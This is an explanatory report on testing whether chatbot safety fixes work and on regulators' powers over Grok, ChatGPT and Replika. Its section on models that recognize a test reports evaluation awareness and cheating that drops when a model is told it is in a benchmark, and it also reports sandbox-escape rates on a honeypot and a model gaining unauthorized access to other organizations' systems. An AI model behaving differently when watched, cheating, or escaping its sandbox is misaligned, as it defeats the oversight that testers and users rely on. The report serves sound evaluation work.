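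Large companies also have more opportunities to break the rules. They sell more drugs, employ more sales staff and inherit the legal problems of companies they buy. Prosecutors may pursue them more often because they can afford large settlements. Total penalties are a particularly poor basis for comparison, since illegally marketing a popular drug tends to bring a larger penalty than illegally marketing an obscure one.

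A fairer measure would be

repeat-violation rate = new violations of the same kind ÷ (number of drugs × years since the first settlement)

If a company with 50 drugs commits five new violations over ten years and a company with five drugs commits one, the larger company has five times as many violations but half the rate (0.01 per drug per year, compared with 0.02). Dividing by sales or prescriptions might be better than dividing by the number of drugs, because a company has more to gain from promoting a bestseller.

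The calculation would need the dates of the violations, since settlements often come years later. Pfizer's 2009 settlement, for example, covered marketing that had begun before the 2004 agreement as well as marketing that continued under it. The calculation would also have to separate a company's own violations from those it inherited through acquisitions. Even then, companies with and without integrity agreements would be difficult to compare. The agreements require extra reviews and reporting, so a company under one could have more recorded violations simply because more people were checking.

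## What tests would show that a chatbot fix worked

A chatbot can give both safe and harmful answers to the same request. To show that a fix worked, testers therefore have to compare how often the chatbot gives harmful answers before and after the fix, using enough conversations to tell a real change from chance.

### Defining the failure and measuring it before the fix

Testers should write down what counts as a failure before they see any results. The definition has to cover borderline cases, such as a refusal that still includes some dangerous information. Testers also have to specify whether they are counting replies or whole conversations. OpenAI didn't specify this when it reported over 95% reliability in long conversations.

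*Online Harms AI Audit* (Steel, Owen and Bridgman, 2026) defines a failed conversation precisely enough for other testers to apply the definition. An AI model pressed four chatbots for harmful content over several turns. A second model gave every reply that wasn't a refusal separate ratings from 1 to 5 for how convincing and how specific it was. The conversation counted as a failure if any reply scored at least 4 on both. A stricter or looser definition could also work, as long as testers use the same one before and after the fix.

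The company should then measure the failure rate of the faulty version. It can do this after withdrawing that version from public use, but only if it has kept the weights, the system prompt and the filter settings. Outside testers usually can't, because the fix replaces the old version in the app.

A test of a fix should include the exact conversations that caused the trouble, but rerunning each one only once will exaggerate the improvement. Suppose 1,000 prompts each have a 10% chance of drawing a harmful answer. Trying each prompt once will produce about 100 failures. If the tester reruns those 100 prompts on the same unrepaired model, only about ten will fail, which looks like a 90% improvement. This is called regression to the mean, the tendency of cases picked for being extreme to look more ordinary the next time. Testers can avoid this by running each original conversation many times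 on the model both before and after the fix.

### New wording, surfaces and users

People outside the repair team should write new versions of the failing requests, and the repair team shouldn't see them. These should include paraphrases, fictional framings and requests that become dangerous gradually. Testers should also run each one on the old model, because the unrepaired models in PatchBench already refused many close variants.

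Testers should check a fix everywhere people can use the chatbot, because results from the programming interface may not apply to the app. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent identical prompts to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through the programming interface and the website, within seconds of each other. Accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher on average through the programming interface. For ChatGPT, the gap was about as large as the difference between GPT 5.3 and GPT 5.4. Adding publicly circulated copies of the companies' system prompts and changing other settings to imitate the website didn't reliably close the gap. Most of the tests measured knowledge and reasoning, so the gap for harmful answers could be larger or smaller.

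Steel and colleagues found a much bigger difference for harmful content. Their attacks on ChatGPT succeeded 62% of the time through the programming interface and 38% of the time on the website. But the website mostly ran a smaller model than the one they had tested through the interface, and sometimes a more powerful one, so they couldn't tell whether the website's safeguards or the different models explained the lower rate.

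Test results can also vary by language. In the same audit, attacks on one Gemini model succeeded in 77% of English conversations and 47% of French ones. Most of the other gaps between the two languages were small, so a company might reasonably test a few languages in depth and sample the rest.

The test accounts should include adults, teenagers, and, if the product allows it, people who are not logged in. Testers also have to decide how the chatbot learns a user's age. Herlin's *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety* reports results from KORA, a set of child-safety tests. Every model did better after testers told it the user was a child of a specific age, and the average score rose by 26 points. A company that states the age in its test prompts could therefore get much better results than a child who never mentions it.

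Test conversations should also vary in length. The open models described earlier lost most of their reliability within six replies, so a test might include single questions, conversations of about ten replies and some of 50 or more. Both audits used sessions with no conversation history, which makes results easier to compare but leaves out chatbots' memory of earlier chats. A retest of ChatGPT's crisis safeguards would need some accounts with weeks of chat history.

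### Grading the answers

The people who grade the answers shouldn't know which version of the chatbot produced them, so the testers can remove the labels and shuffle the old and new answers together. They can also have two people grade some of the same answers to see how often they agree. In a large test, a language model can do most of the grading. Steel and colleagues chose judge models from a company whose products they weren't testing, so that no chatbot graded its own answers, and had people review the judged conversations for errors.

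Even a fairly accurate grader can distort the result when failures are rare. Suppose a grader catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. If the true failure rate is 4%, the grader will report about 5.5% (0.90 × 4% + 0.02 × 96%). If a fix halves the true rate to 2%, it will report about 3.8%. The company would seem to have cut failures by about a third when it had cut them by half. A hand-checked sample lets the testers estimate the grader's error rates and correct for them.

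The test also needs harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones, to measure how many the repaired chatbot refuses. Counting refusals in ordinary use isn't enough. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that in early testing Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocked requests with Claude Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1. Anthropic says the safeguards are as strong as before. If so, users gained a lot, but blocks would also have fallen if the filters had started missing dangerous requests. Separate error rates for harmful and harmless requests would show which happened.

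### How many conversations a test needs

Suppose that a repaired chatbot gets through 300 test conversations without a failure. Its true failure rate could still be above zero. If the rate is p and the conversations are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 1%

If a test finds no failures, dividing 3 by the number of conversations gives an approximate upper bound on the failure rate. For 300 conversations, that bound is 1%. At a million such conversations a week, a 1% rate would mean 10,000 failures. The true number may be far lower, but the test can't rule out 10,000. To lower the bound to 100 failures a week, the testers would need about 30,000 conversations without a failure.

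Comparing two rates takes more conversations, because chance affects both. The usual formula for the number of conversations in each test is

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ is the failure rate before the fix and p₂ is the rate after it. The 7.84 comes from two conventional choices: a 5% risk of seeing a difference when there is none, and an 80% chance of detecting a real one, which statisticians call 80% power. The formula gives these sizes when a fix halves the failure rate:

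| Failure rate before and after | Conversations in each test |
|---|---|
| 40% and 20% | 80 |
| 4% and 2% | 1,140 |
| 0.4% and 0.2% | 11,700 |

A handful of reporters can therefore show that a very common fault has become much rarer, but showing the same for a fault that was already rare takes a large test. Small improvements also take a large test to detect. Detecting a fall from 53% to 41%, like the one between CCDH's tests of ChatGPT, would take about 270 independent prompts in each test, and CCDH used 120.

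All of these figures depend on independent conversations. Repeated runs of the same prompt aren't independent, which was the difficulty with CCDH's 1,200 responses to 60 prompts. Researchers often adjust for this with the formula

effective sample = total runs ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × r]

where m is the number of runs per prompt, and r measures how alike the results for one prompt are, from 0 (no more alike than results for different prompts) to 1 (always the same). Suppose that a tester runs 15 prompts 20 times each and gets no failures. That is 300 runs, but if r is 0.5 the effective sample is only about 29, and the upper bound rises from 1% to about 10%. The tester would learn more from 300 different prompts.

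The same caution applies to good results in published audits. Steel and colleagues got harmful content from Claude's smallest model, Haiku, in about one of 60 runs through the programming interface. Even if those runs had been independent, the upper bound on the true rate would be nearly 8%, and they weren't independent, because they repeated only ten harmful goals in two languages. Gemini's rate was 62%, a gap too large to be luck, so the audit does show that Claude resisted these attacks far better than Gemini.

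### Repeating the test

A test result applies to the version tested, and outsiders may not know when that version has changed. Kirgis and colleagues note that companies update their models many times a year, often without announcing it. In KORA's tests, OpenAI's score rose by nearly 40 points from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2, but GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4 both scored lower than GPT-5.2. According to Herlin, scores also fell by about 11 points over three consecutive Grok releases.

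A company should repeat the test after every change to the model, system prompt or filters, and at fixed intervals in case something else has changed. Programmers call this regression testing and routinely use it to check that new code hasn't brought back an old bug. The company could run a few hundred conversations after a minor edit and the full test before releasing a new model.

Frequent testing brings false alarms. If a company compares each month's result with the baseline and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm each time, it has about a 46% chance of at least one during a year in which nothing changes (1 − 0.95¹²). After a worrying result, the company should run a second test with new conversations before concluding that the fault is back. If the harm is serious, it can restrict the feature in the meantime.

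### Why complaints can fall without a fix

Complaints can fall even when a fix hasn't worked, though companies often cite the drop as a sign that it has. People report a fault more often while it is in the news. If a chatbot keeps giving 1,000 harmful answers every week and the share that users report drops from 5% to 1% as attention fades, weekly reports will fall from 50 to 10.

Regression to the mean has a similar effect. Suppose a company normally gets about 20 complaints a week, with some weeks as low as 10 and a few as high as 40. It is most likely to announce a fix right after a week with 40 complaints. The next week's count will probably be closer to 20 whatever the company does.

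A comparison group would help separate the fix's effect from news coverage and ordinary swings in complaints. The company could check whether complaints also fell for a similar fault that it hadn't tried to fix. Better still, since rollouts are often gradual anyway, it could choose at random which users get the fix on the first day and which get it on the third. News coverage and ordinary swings would then affect both groups equally, so a difference between them would be good evidence that the fix works. For a fault that could kill someone, even a two-day delay may be hard to justify.

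### Models that recognize a test

A chatbot might also behave better in a test than it does with users. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that AI systems are losing several of the properties that make it possible to monitor them. In 96% of runs of one test before its release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report. This doesn't mean that the model was sure it was being evaluated or that it acted differently as a result.

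Even a large improvement on a test can be hard to interpret. Anthropic built a test called Siren in which models do routine work inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what they can reach. The sandbox has a deliberate weakness, and something useful lies outside it. *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 misused outside resources in 25.8% of cases and Mythos 5.1 in 12.7%, while the rates for Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models were between 0.6% and 1.6%. Anthropic thinks its training on respecting boundaries may have helped but hasn't fully established the cause. The newer models may be more careful, or they may be better at spotting a trap, and the falling rate alone isn't enough to tell which.

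Testers can measure how much a model's behavior changes when it recognizes a test by running the same test with and without a hint that it is one. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line telling the model that its task was part of a benchmark. Fable 5.2, which has the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, then cheated 7% of the time instead of 34%. The older Fable 5.1 hardly changed, going from 57% to 53%. This was a quick experiment in a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative, but chatbot companies could easily copy the method. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) argues that developers should publish this kind of result, because readers who know only how often a model suspects a test can't tell how much that suspicion changes its behavior.

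Ordinary chatbots may be less likely than AI agents to recognize that they are being tested, since a short message from a distressed teenager is easier to imitate than a company's computer network. Test messages could still reveal the test if they are unusually tidy or reach the harmful request too quickly. Testers could base their conversations on real ones that users have agreed to share, including the spelling mistakes and changes of subject.

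### Real conversations and harm to users

Monitoring real conversations avoids most of these problems, because the users are real and bring up subjects that testers might not think of. But failures are hard to find. If one conversation in 1,000 touches on a dangerous subject and the chatbot handles 4% of those badly, reviewers would have to read about 25,000 random conversations to find one failure. Companies therefore use classifiers to pick out conversations for review, so the failure count depends on which conversations they flag.

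A company can estimate what its classifiers miss by also reviewing a random sample of the conversations they didn't flag. Suppose a classifier flags 10,000 out of a million conversations, and reviewers find 400 failures among them. The reviewers then read 3,000 of the other 990,000 conversations and find three more failures. That rate, 0.1%, implies about 990 failures among the unflagged conversations, more than twice as many as the company had found. The estimate is rough, since finding three failures in the sample is compatible with a total of anywhere from about 200 to 2,900 among the unflagged conversations.

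A first search for harmful behavior can easily miss incidents. Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 of its transcripts from cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. It found the same four incidents and no others as serious. These transcripts came from tests and training, not conversations with users, but the scan suggests that a large company could search for a known fault on a similar scale.

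Searching users' conversations is more intrusive. People tell chatbots about suicidal thoughts, illnesses and affairs, and many would object to strangers reading what they wrote. Sidhu and colleagues note that logging user data raises privacy concerns even when companies replace names with codes or combine the data, and cite research on attacks that can still identify people. Herlin argues that companies should share anonymized usage data with researchers, as happens in healthcare and education, because only the companies can now see what children ask and when they are in distress. A more cautious arrangement would let an auditor check the company's sampling and grading on site and publish only the totals.

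A fix is meant to prevent harm to people, but injuries, deaths and hospital visits are usually too rare and too slow to show whether a particular fix worked. By the same formula as before, detecting a halving in cases with 80% power takes about 47 cases in the earlier period. If a fault led to ten known injuries a year, a company would need almost five years of data from before the fix and another five from after it. By then it would have replaced the model many times. Investigators would also have to decide what part the chatbot played in each case, and some families never learn what was in the conversations. Deaths and injuries should still prompt an investigation, because one case can expose a fault that every test missed.

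For most behavioral fixes, the best evidence would be a similar drop in the measured rate of harmful behavior in both the controlled test and real conversations. If the rate drops only in the test, the company may have trained the chatbot for the test, or the chatbot may have recognized that it was being tested. If the rate drops only in real conversations, users may have changed what they ask, or the classifier may be missing more failures.

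### Who should run the tests

The company is in the best position to run the comparison because it has both versions and as much computing power as it needs. But it has a stake in the result, so an outside laboratory could write the hidden variants, choose the graders and publish the results, while the company provides access to both versions.

Testers would need access to the old and new versions side by side, accounts of every type (including teenage ones), and a record of which model and filters handled each message. They would also need permission to send large numbers of messages. Wang and colleagues limited themselves to 150 queries every three hours to respect the companies' limits and avoid triggering their bot detection. At that pace, 1,140 single questions would take about a day, but 1,140 conversations of 20 messages each would take 19 days. Testers would then have to repeat the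 test on the second version.

Outsiders can't test some faults even with this access. Steel and colleagues left out child sexual abuse material because of its legal status. Someone with legal authority must therefore retest Grok's worst failures, or testers must check them indirectly, such as by seeing whether the system recognizes that harmless pictures of children show minors. For images of adults, testers can use photographs of people who have agreed to take part, as the Reuters reporters did.

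No common standard yet requires this kind of before-and-after test, though several components exist. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) reports that Anthropic now runs Siren on new Claude models before deployment. This makes Siren a kind of regression test, although the company is testing its own models. Wang and colleagues released a free tool for monitoring chatbots through their public websites. Sidhu and colleagues found no standardized requirements for monitoring or reporting AI incidents and have proposed guidelines and a reporting template. The annual audit that xAI has promised Canada's privacy commissioner could become the first long-running retest of a major chatbot fix, if the auditors repeat the same requests each year and add new ones.

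Companies can reasonably object to the cost. Three surfaces, two languages, three account types and two conversation lengths make 36 combinations, so running 300 conversations in each would take 10,800 per version. OpenAI or Google can afford that with automated testing, but it would burden a small company like Character.AI, particularly if people had to check many of the grades. A sensible compromise would be to run a few conversations in every combination, run more in those where users have been harmed, and save the full test for major updates.

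The other objection is that companies will train their models to pass. If the test prompts are public, a company can add them to its training data. Keeping the prompts secret helps only for a while, because the tester has to send them to the company's servers, where the company can read them. The laboratory could keep each set of prompts hidden for one round, then publish it with the results so that others can check the grading, and write a new set for the next round. It should also repeat some old prompts, since only those allow a direct comparison over time. A chatbot that does much better on the old prompts than on the new ones has probably been trained to pass the test, at least if the two sets were equally hard for the version before the fix.

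## Who can require proof that a fix worked

A proper test of a fix requires the old version of the chatbot, every type of user account, and records that only the company holds. Several public authorities can require a company to hand over such evidence, and some can test the product themselves. But as of early December 2026, none of the authorities that have acted against Grok, ChatGPT or the companion chatbot Replika appears to have published measurements of the chatbot's behavior before and after a fix.

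The authorities' powers differ:

| Authority | Demand evidence | Retest the product | Order a change | Punish recurrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom (UK) | Yes | Yes, and it can make a company run tests | Yes, after a final decision | Fines up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue |
| European Commission, Digital Services Act | Yes | Yes, with outside experts | Yes, even before a final decision in urgent cases | Fines up to 6% of worldwide turnover |
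| European Commission, AI Act | Yes | Yes, with direct access to the model | Yes, including withdrawal | Fines up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| Italy's data protection authority | Yes | Yes | Yes | Fines |
| US state attorneys general | Yes | No special access without a court's help | Through a court or a settlement | Penalties set by a court |
| US Federal Trade Commission | Yes | No special access without an order or a settlement | Yes, by its own order or through a court | Penalties, mainly for breaking an earlier order |
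| Users suing under California's chatbot law | During a lawsuit | No special access without a court's help | Through a court | Damages |

### Ofcom's open investigation

Britain's Online Safety Act requires sites where people share content to assess the risk of illegal material, take proportionate steps to keep users from encountering it, and remove it quickly. Ofcom, the communications regulator, opened a formal investigation of X on January 12, 2026, two days before X announced its main block on undressing real people.

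The case continued after the announcement. In *Investigation into X, and scope of the Online Safety Act* (2026), published on February 3, Ofcom acknowledged that X said it had taken measures, but Ofcom continued to send the company legally binding requests for information. A company that doesn't answer accurately, completely and on time can expect a fine. These fines can be small. In September, Ofcom (2026) fined a pornography provider £700,000 for having no age checks but only £30,000 for ignoring an information request. A large company might willingly pay £30,000 to keep damaging test results private, although Ofcom can fine it far more.

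The February update also described a gap in the law. The Act covers services on which users encounter one another's content, search services, and services that publish pornography. A chatbot that does none of these things is outside the Act. Even when the Act covers a chatbot, it generally doesn't cover images the chatbot makes without searching the internet, unless they are pornographic or users can share them with the chatbot's other users.

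Ofcom could therefore investigate how Grok's images spread on X, but not how the standalone Grok service created illegal ones. This gap mattered because xAI's fixes had worked much better on the public account than in private. Ofcom said it was considering a narrower case against xAI over age checks for pornography. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces privacy law, opened an investigation of both companies. It covers the safeguards against generating harmful images, so it could fill part of the gap.

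By October 14 Ofcom had still made no findings. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) reports that Ofcom had discovered a problem separate from the Grok images. Under specific conditions, some accounts without a verified age could see pornography that X had placed behind an age check. X changed its system immediately after Ofcom raised the concern. Ofcom then narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content and set aside the part about protecting children, though it may return to that part.

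This gave users a quick result. But Ofcom didn't say in its notice how many accounts the fault affected or how anyone checked the repair. Because Ofcom made no finding, a later failure would also be harder to treat as a repeat violation.

As follow-up in another case, X has begun sending Ofcom quarterly reports on how it handles users' complaints about suspected hate and terror content, according to Ofcom's *Monitoring X’s response to hate and terror content, and Grok investigation latest* (2026). The first report showed that X was reviewing complaints faster, but Ofcom still had concerns about how effectively X removed illegal content, according to Telecompaper's *Ofcom updates on X content monitoring and Grok investigation*. Figures on speed alone would have made X's response look successful.

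### The European Commission's case against X

The European Commission opened its own Grok case on January 26 under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create. In *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the Commission said it would examine whether X had properly assessed Grok's risks, including the spread of illegal images and harm to people's mental and physical well-being. It would also examine whether X had sent the Commission a special risk report before adding Grok's functions to the platform.

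According to Bellissens (2026), in *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*, the Commission may impose measures if X makes no significant change, or it may accept commitments from X. These commitments can be stronger than a company's announcement, because the Act lets the Commission make them binding and reopen the case if the company breaks them. If X made a binding commitment to block certain images, it could not quietly change that setting without breaching a legal duty.

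The case was still undecided on December 3, when *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) called it a critical test of the law. By then X had produced three annual risk reports, none of which assessed Grok. One classified the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X should have included Grok because it is either part of X or a related system. If platforms can choose which services to assess, a regulator that relies on their reports will miss faults in the services they leave out.

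In an earlier case that has gone further, the Commission fined X €120 million in late 2025 for other violations and accepted the company's proposed remedies on July 15, 2026. Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026) and BSS's *EU accepts X's plan to fix digital content violations* (2026) both report the acceptance. Accepting a plan comes before the repair, so it is closer to the FDA agreeing with a factory's proposed corrections than to the FDA issuing a close-out letter.

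The Digital Services Act takes repeat violations into account. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), which concerns fraudulent advertisements, says a fine must be proportionate to the "nature, gravity, recurrence and duration" of the violation. The Commission's preliminary view is that Meta "failed to learn from previous experiences", because the risk stayed largely unchanged over the company's first four annual reports. Meta can still contest this.

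### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act could close some of the gaps in platform law, because it regulates AI models wherever people use them. Its duties for providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Grok, took effect in August 2025. The Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026.

Under Article 91 of the Act, the Commission can demand a provider's documents, including the results of its safety tests. If these aren't enough to judge whether the provider is complying, Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, through a programming interface or other technical means. Under Article 93, it can then request that the provider comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that refuses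 any of these requests can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

On paper, this is the best legal basis for a retest by a public authority. Commission experts could run variants of the failing prompts that the company hasn't seen and compare the results with the company's own. But access to the model may not include access to the whole chatbot or to the version from before the fix.

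The Commission's strongest powers over a model's behavior depend on whether the model poses a "systemic risk". The Act defines this as a large-scale risk that comes from the most capable models, which can include serious effects on public health or fundamental rights. Bad answers to hundreds of thousands of people in crisis might qualify, but a rare fault affecting a few users probably wouldn't. Providers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents and "possible corrective measures" to the Commission. The word "possible" weakens this duty, because a company could describe a planned fix without showing that it had worked.

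The Act has separate rules on corrective action for AI systems, the finished products built on models. Article 20 requires providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system that breaks the rules. Most ordinary chatbots fall outside that category. Under Article 79, authorities can examine other systems that endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. If a system breaks the Act's rules, they can give the company at most 15 working days to correct or withdraw it. The company must correct every affected system it has put on the EU market, so a fix to its website should also reach its app. But a chatbot can give dangerous advice without breaking a specific rule in the Act, and this deadline may not help in such cases.

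The EU now has a specific rule against image abuse, a ban on AI nudification tools that took effect in early December 2026. Vergnolle questions whether adding such provisions is better than vigorously enforcing existing ones.

### How Italy checked Replika's age gate

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, has already examined a chatbot company's fix and published a verdict, which most of these laws only permit. Replika, made by the American company Luka, lets people create a virtual friend, therapist or romantic partner. In February 2023 the Garante ordered a block on the app. Luka said it excluded minors, but it had no way of checking users' ages when they registered or later.

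Luka then introduced an age check. After technical assessments, the Garante said in a May 2025 press release that the check "continues to be deficient in several respects". The Garante fined Luka €5 million, ordered it to comply with European privacy law, and opened a new investigation into how it had trained the model. Luka appealed.

The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, judged the repair separately from the original violation. The European Data Protection Board's *AI: the Italian Supervisory Authority fines company behind chatbot “Replika”* (2025) reports that the decision included both a fine and a compliance order, so Luka, Replika's developer, couldn't settle the matter just by paying.

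The decision came on April 10, 2025, more than two years after the block. The published summaries also omit the number of minors who got past the new check, so nobody can use them to tell whether a later version is better. Privacy law applied to the age check because a company needs a legal basis to process personal data, especially a child's. It would be less suited to dealing with a chatbot that flatters adults.

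### What 42 attorneys general asked for

The United States has no federal law that requires a chatbot company to prove that a fix worked. In December 2025, attorneys general from 42 states and territories asked for such proof. They wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, xAI and Character Technologies, and asked them to commit to changes by January 16, 2026, according to the Connecticut Attorney General's *Attorney General Tong Joins Bipartisan Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025).

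The letter concerned sycophantic and delusional answers. According to the law firm Fox Rothschild's summary, *40 State AGs Warn Against Delusional LLM Outputs* (2025), the attorneys general asked for "well-documented recall procedures with provable track records of success". They also asked for safety tests with published results, published timelines for detecting and responding to problems, and independent audits that state and federal regulators could review. They wanted academics and civil society groups to be able to test models before release without retaliation.

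A track record of recalls would be meaningful proof only if companies reported both whether each recall reached users and whether it fixed the problem, including for recalls with disappointing results. If reaching users were the only test, OpenAI's rollback in April 2025 would count as a success, even though the restored version was still too flattering.

A company can ignore the letter without breaking any law, but the attorneys general warned that existing laws on defective products, deceptive practices and children's privacy might apply. Five of the eight states that sued OpenAI the following October had signed the letter.

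California has gone further and passed a companion chatbot law, SB 243. It requires operators to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, and it adds protections for minors. From July 2027, operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention on these protocols and on how many times they referred users to crisis services. *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) points out that the law also lets people sue without waiting for a regulator.

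Neither the required count nor OpenAI's statement that it was showing more hotlines to teenagers shows how many people in danger the chatbot missed. The state would learn much more from an outside check on a sample of high-risk conversations.

### Lawsuits over alleged failures to fix

State consumer protection laws generally forbid companies from misleading customers, and several states now argue that these laws cover claims about chatbot safety. None of the states' accusations has been proven yet.

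Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, asking the court to stop the company from offering ChatGPT to minors and from developing models without third-party guardrails, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. Calvert (2026), in *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, thinks other plaintiffs will probably use the suit as a guide, whether or not Florida wins.

Eight more states sued OpenAI on October 14. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), they allege that the company designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and misled consumers about its safety. They want court orders changing how ChatGPT works, and some of their demands would restrict self-improving models unless the models could be shown to align with human values. OpenAI pointed to its parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users. The company could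 face large payments, since Meta had agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety not long before, according to Levy's *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (2026).

Oregon's suit against OpenAI, filed on November 17, is more directly about a fix. The state alleges that the safeguards in ChatGPT for Teens are easy to bypass and that parents got no alert when a young user asked about suicide, self-harm, eating disorders or mental health, according to OPB's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026). The state is seeking stronger safeguards and at least $2.035 billion. In the Oregon Department of Justice's *AG Rayfield Launches “Keeping Kids Safe” Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI* (2026), Attorney General Dan Rayfield says the company has "failed to meaningfully fix" its platform.

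A missing alert about suicide would contradict what OpenAI told parents, if the conversation was serious enough to trigger one and the accounts had been linked for long enough. OpenAI had not announced alerts about mental health in general. Rayfield told OPB that no specific incident in Oregon had led to the suit, so the state may depend heavily on outside tests such as CCDH's.

On November 23, Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies over Grok. Virginia alleges that X's January statements about its changes were "false, deceptive or misleading" because users could still make nonconsensual sexualized images in the standalone app and on the website, according to OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026), an Associated Press report. The state also alleges that users openly traded prompts for getting around Grok's limits and that the companies responded slowly.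 It wants $2,500 for each willful violation and an order against further violations.

If Virginia wins on this point, announcing a fix that doesn't work could become expensive. X has a possible defense because its January 14 statement didn't mention the app or website. The court may have to decide whether an ordinary reader would have understood that the fix didn't cover them.

Both Grok suits rely heavily on journalists' reports. As the cases proceed, the states can demand internal records, which could include the before-and-after figures that xAI told Canada's privacy commissioner it couldn't produce. A settlement could also require regular outside testing, much as drug companies' integrity agreements require outside reviews.

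### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces national consumer protection law, sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for documents on October 14, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). Each demand runs to more than 50 pages and covers security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of Curi's account, *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). Curi's source said the agency also plans to make top executives testify.

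Asking about both marketing and safeguards makes sense, because the FTC can compare what a company told the public with what the company knew. But the demands are for gathering evidence and don't mean that either company broke the law.

The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive practice under its main statute, but it can seek penalties if the company violates an order that resulted from that first case. If an order required a chatbot to pass a stated test and keep passing it, the agency could therefore seek penalties if the harmful behavior came back and the chatbot failed the test.

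The FTC may also hinder states that want fixes. In July 2026, it proposed a policy statement warning that companies that "alter or steer" a model's outputs to comply with laws in Colorado and other states risk deceiving consumers, according to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*. The FTC seems unlikely to object to a chatbot offering a suicidal teenager a hotline, but nearly every behavioral fix steers a model's outputs. A company facing a state order could therefore cite the policy as a reason to resist, at least until someone clarifies where it applies.

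### What stronger enforcement would cost

The most obvious drawback of these investigations is how long they take. Ofcom had investigated X for nine months without reaching even a provisional decision. The Commission opened its Meta case in April 2024 and took more than two and a half years to issue preliminary findings. Ofcom says that a fair process makes its decisions "stick", and companies do need a chance to respond. But xAI announced its main fixes within weeks of the surge in image abuse, and it changed Grok again by June. By the time a regulator reaches a final decision, the version of the chatbot it investigated may no longer be available.

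Regulators can make their orders last longer by specifying how a chatbot must behave instead of what a particular version must contain. An order to install a particular filter becomes outdated when the company replaces the model, but a limit on the harmful-response rate, tested with new prompts everywhere the company offers the chatbot, would apply to the next model too. In urgent cases, temporary restrictions could protect people during the investigation. These restrictions should be narrow and have an end date, because a mistaken one would take effect before the company had been fully heard.

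Enforcement can also discourage companies from looking for faults or admitting them. Suppose that a company finds 10,000 violations that nobody else knows about, and that each would cost it $2,500. If it publishes them, it could owe $25 million. If it says nothing and has a 20% chance of being caught, its expected cost is only $5 million. A company that thinks this way will stay silent unless the law makes hiding a fault more expensive. In this example, the penalty for concealment would have to exceed $100 million for honesty to be cheaper:

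0.20 × ($25 million + concealment penalty) > $25 million

Lower penalties for companies that report promptly would reduce that figure. American product law already combines the two approaches, with a duty to report serious defects and CPSC's Fast Track program. A similar arrangement for chatbots would need a clear definition of a reportable fault, or companies would send the regulator too many reports of trivial ones.

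The harm to speech is harder to calculate. Ofcom can ask a court to make internet providers block a site, but it says it is unlikely to do so routinely because of the effect on freedom of expression. Florida has asked to keep all minors off ChatGPT, which would also stop them from using it for homework. Narrower orders can do harm too if they lead a company to make its chatbot refuse harmless requests, so an order should limit mistaken refusals.

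Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) compares the FTC's AI policy to the 1978 dispute over its proposal to limit television advertisements for sugary food during children's programs. The Washington Post's editorial board mocked the agency as a "great national nanny", and Congress later cut back its powers. Concern about overreach is reasonable, particularly for political subjects, because a government that can order a chatbot to stop spreading extremist claims could use the same power against its critics.

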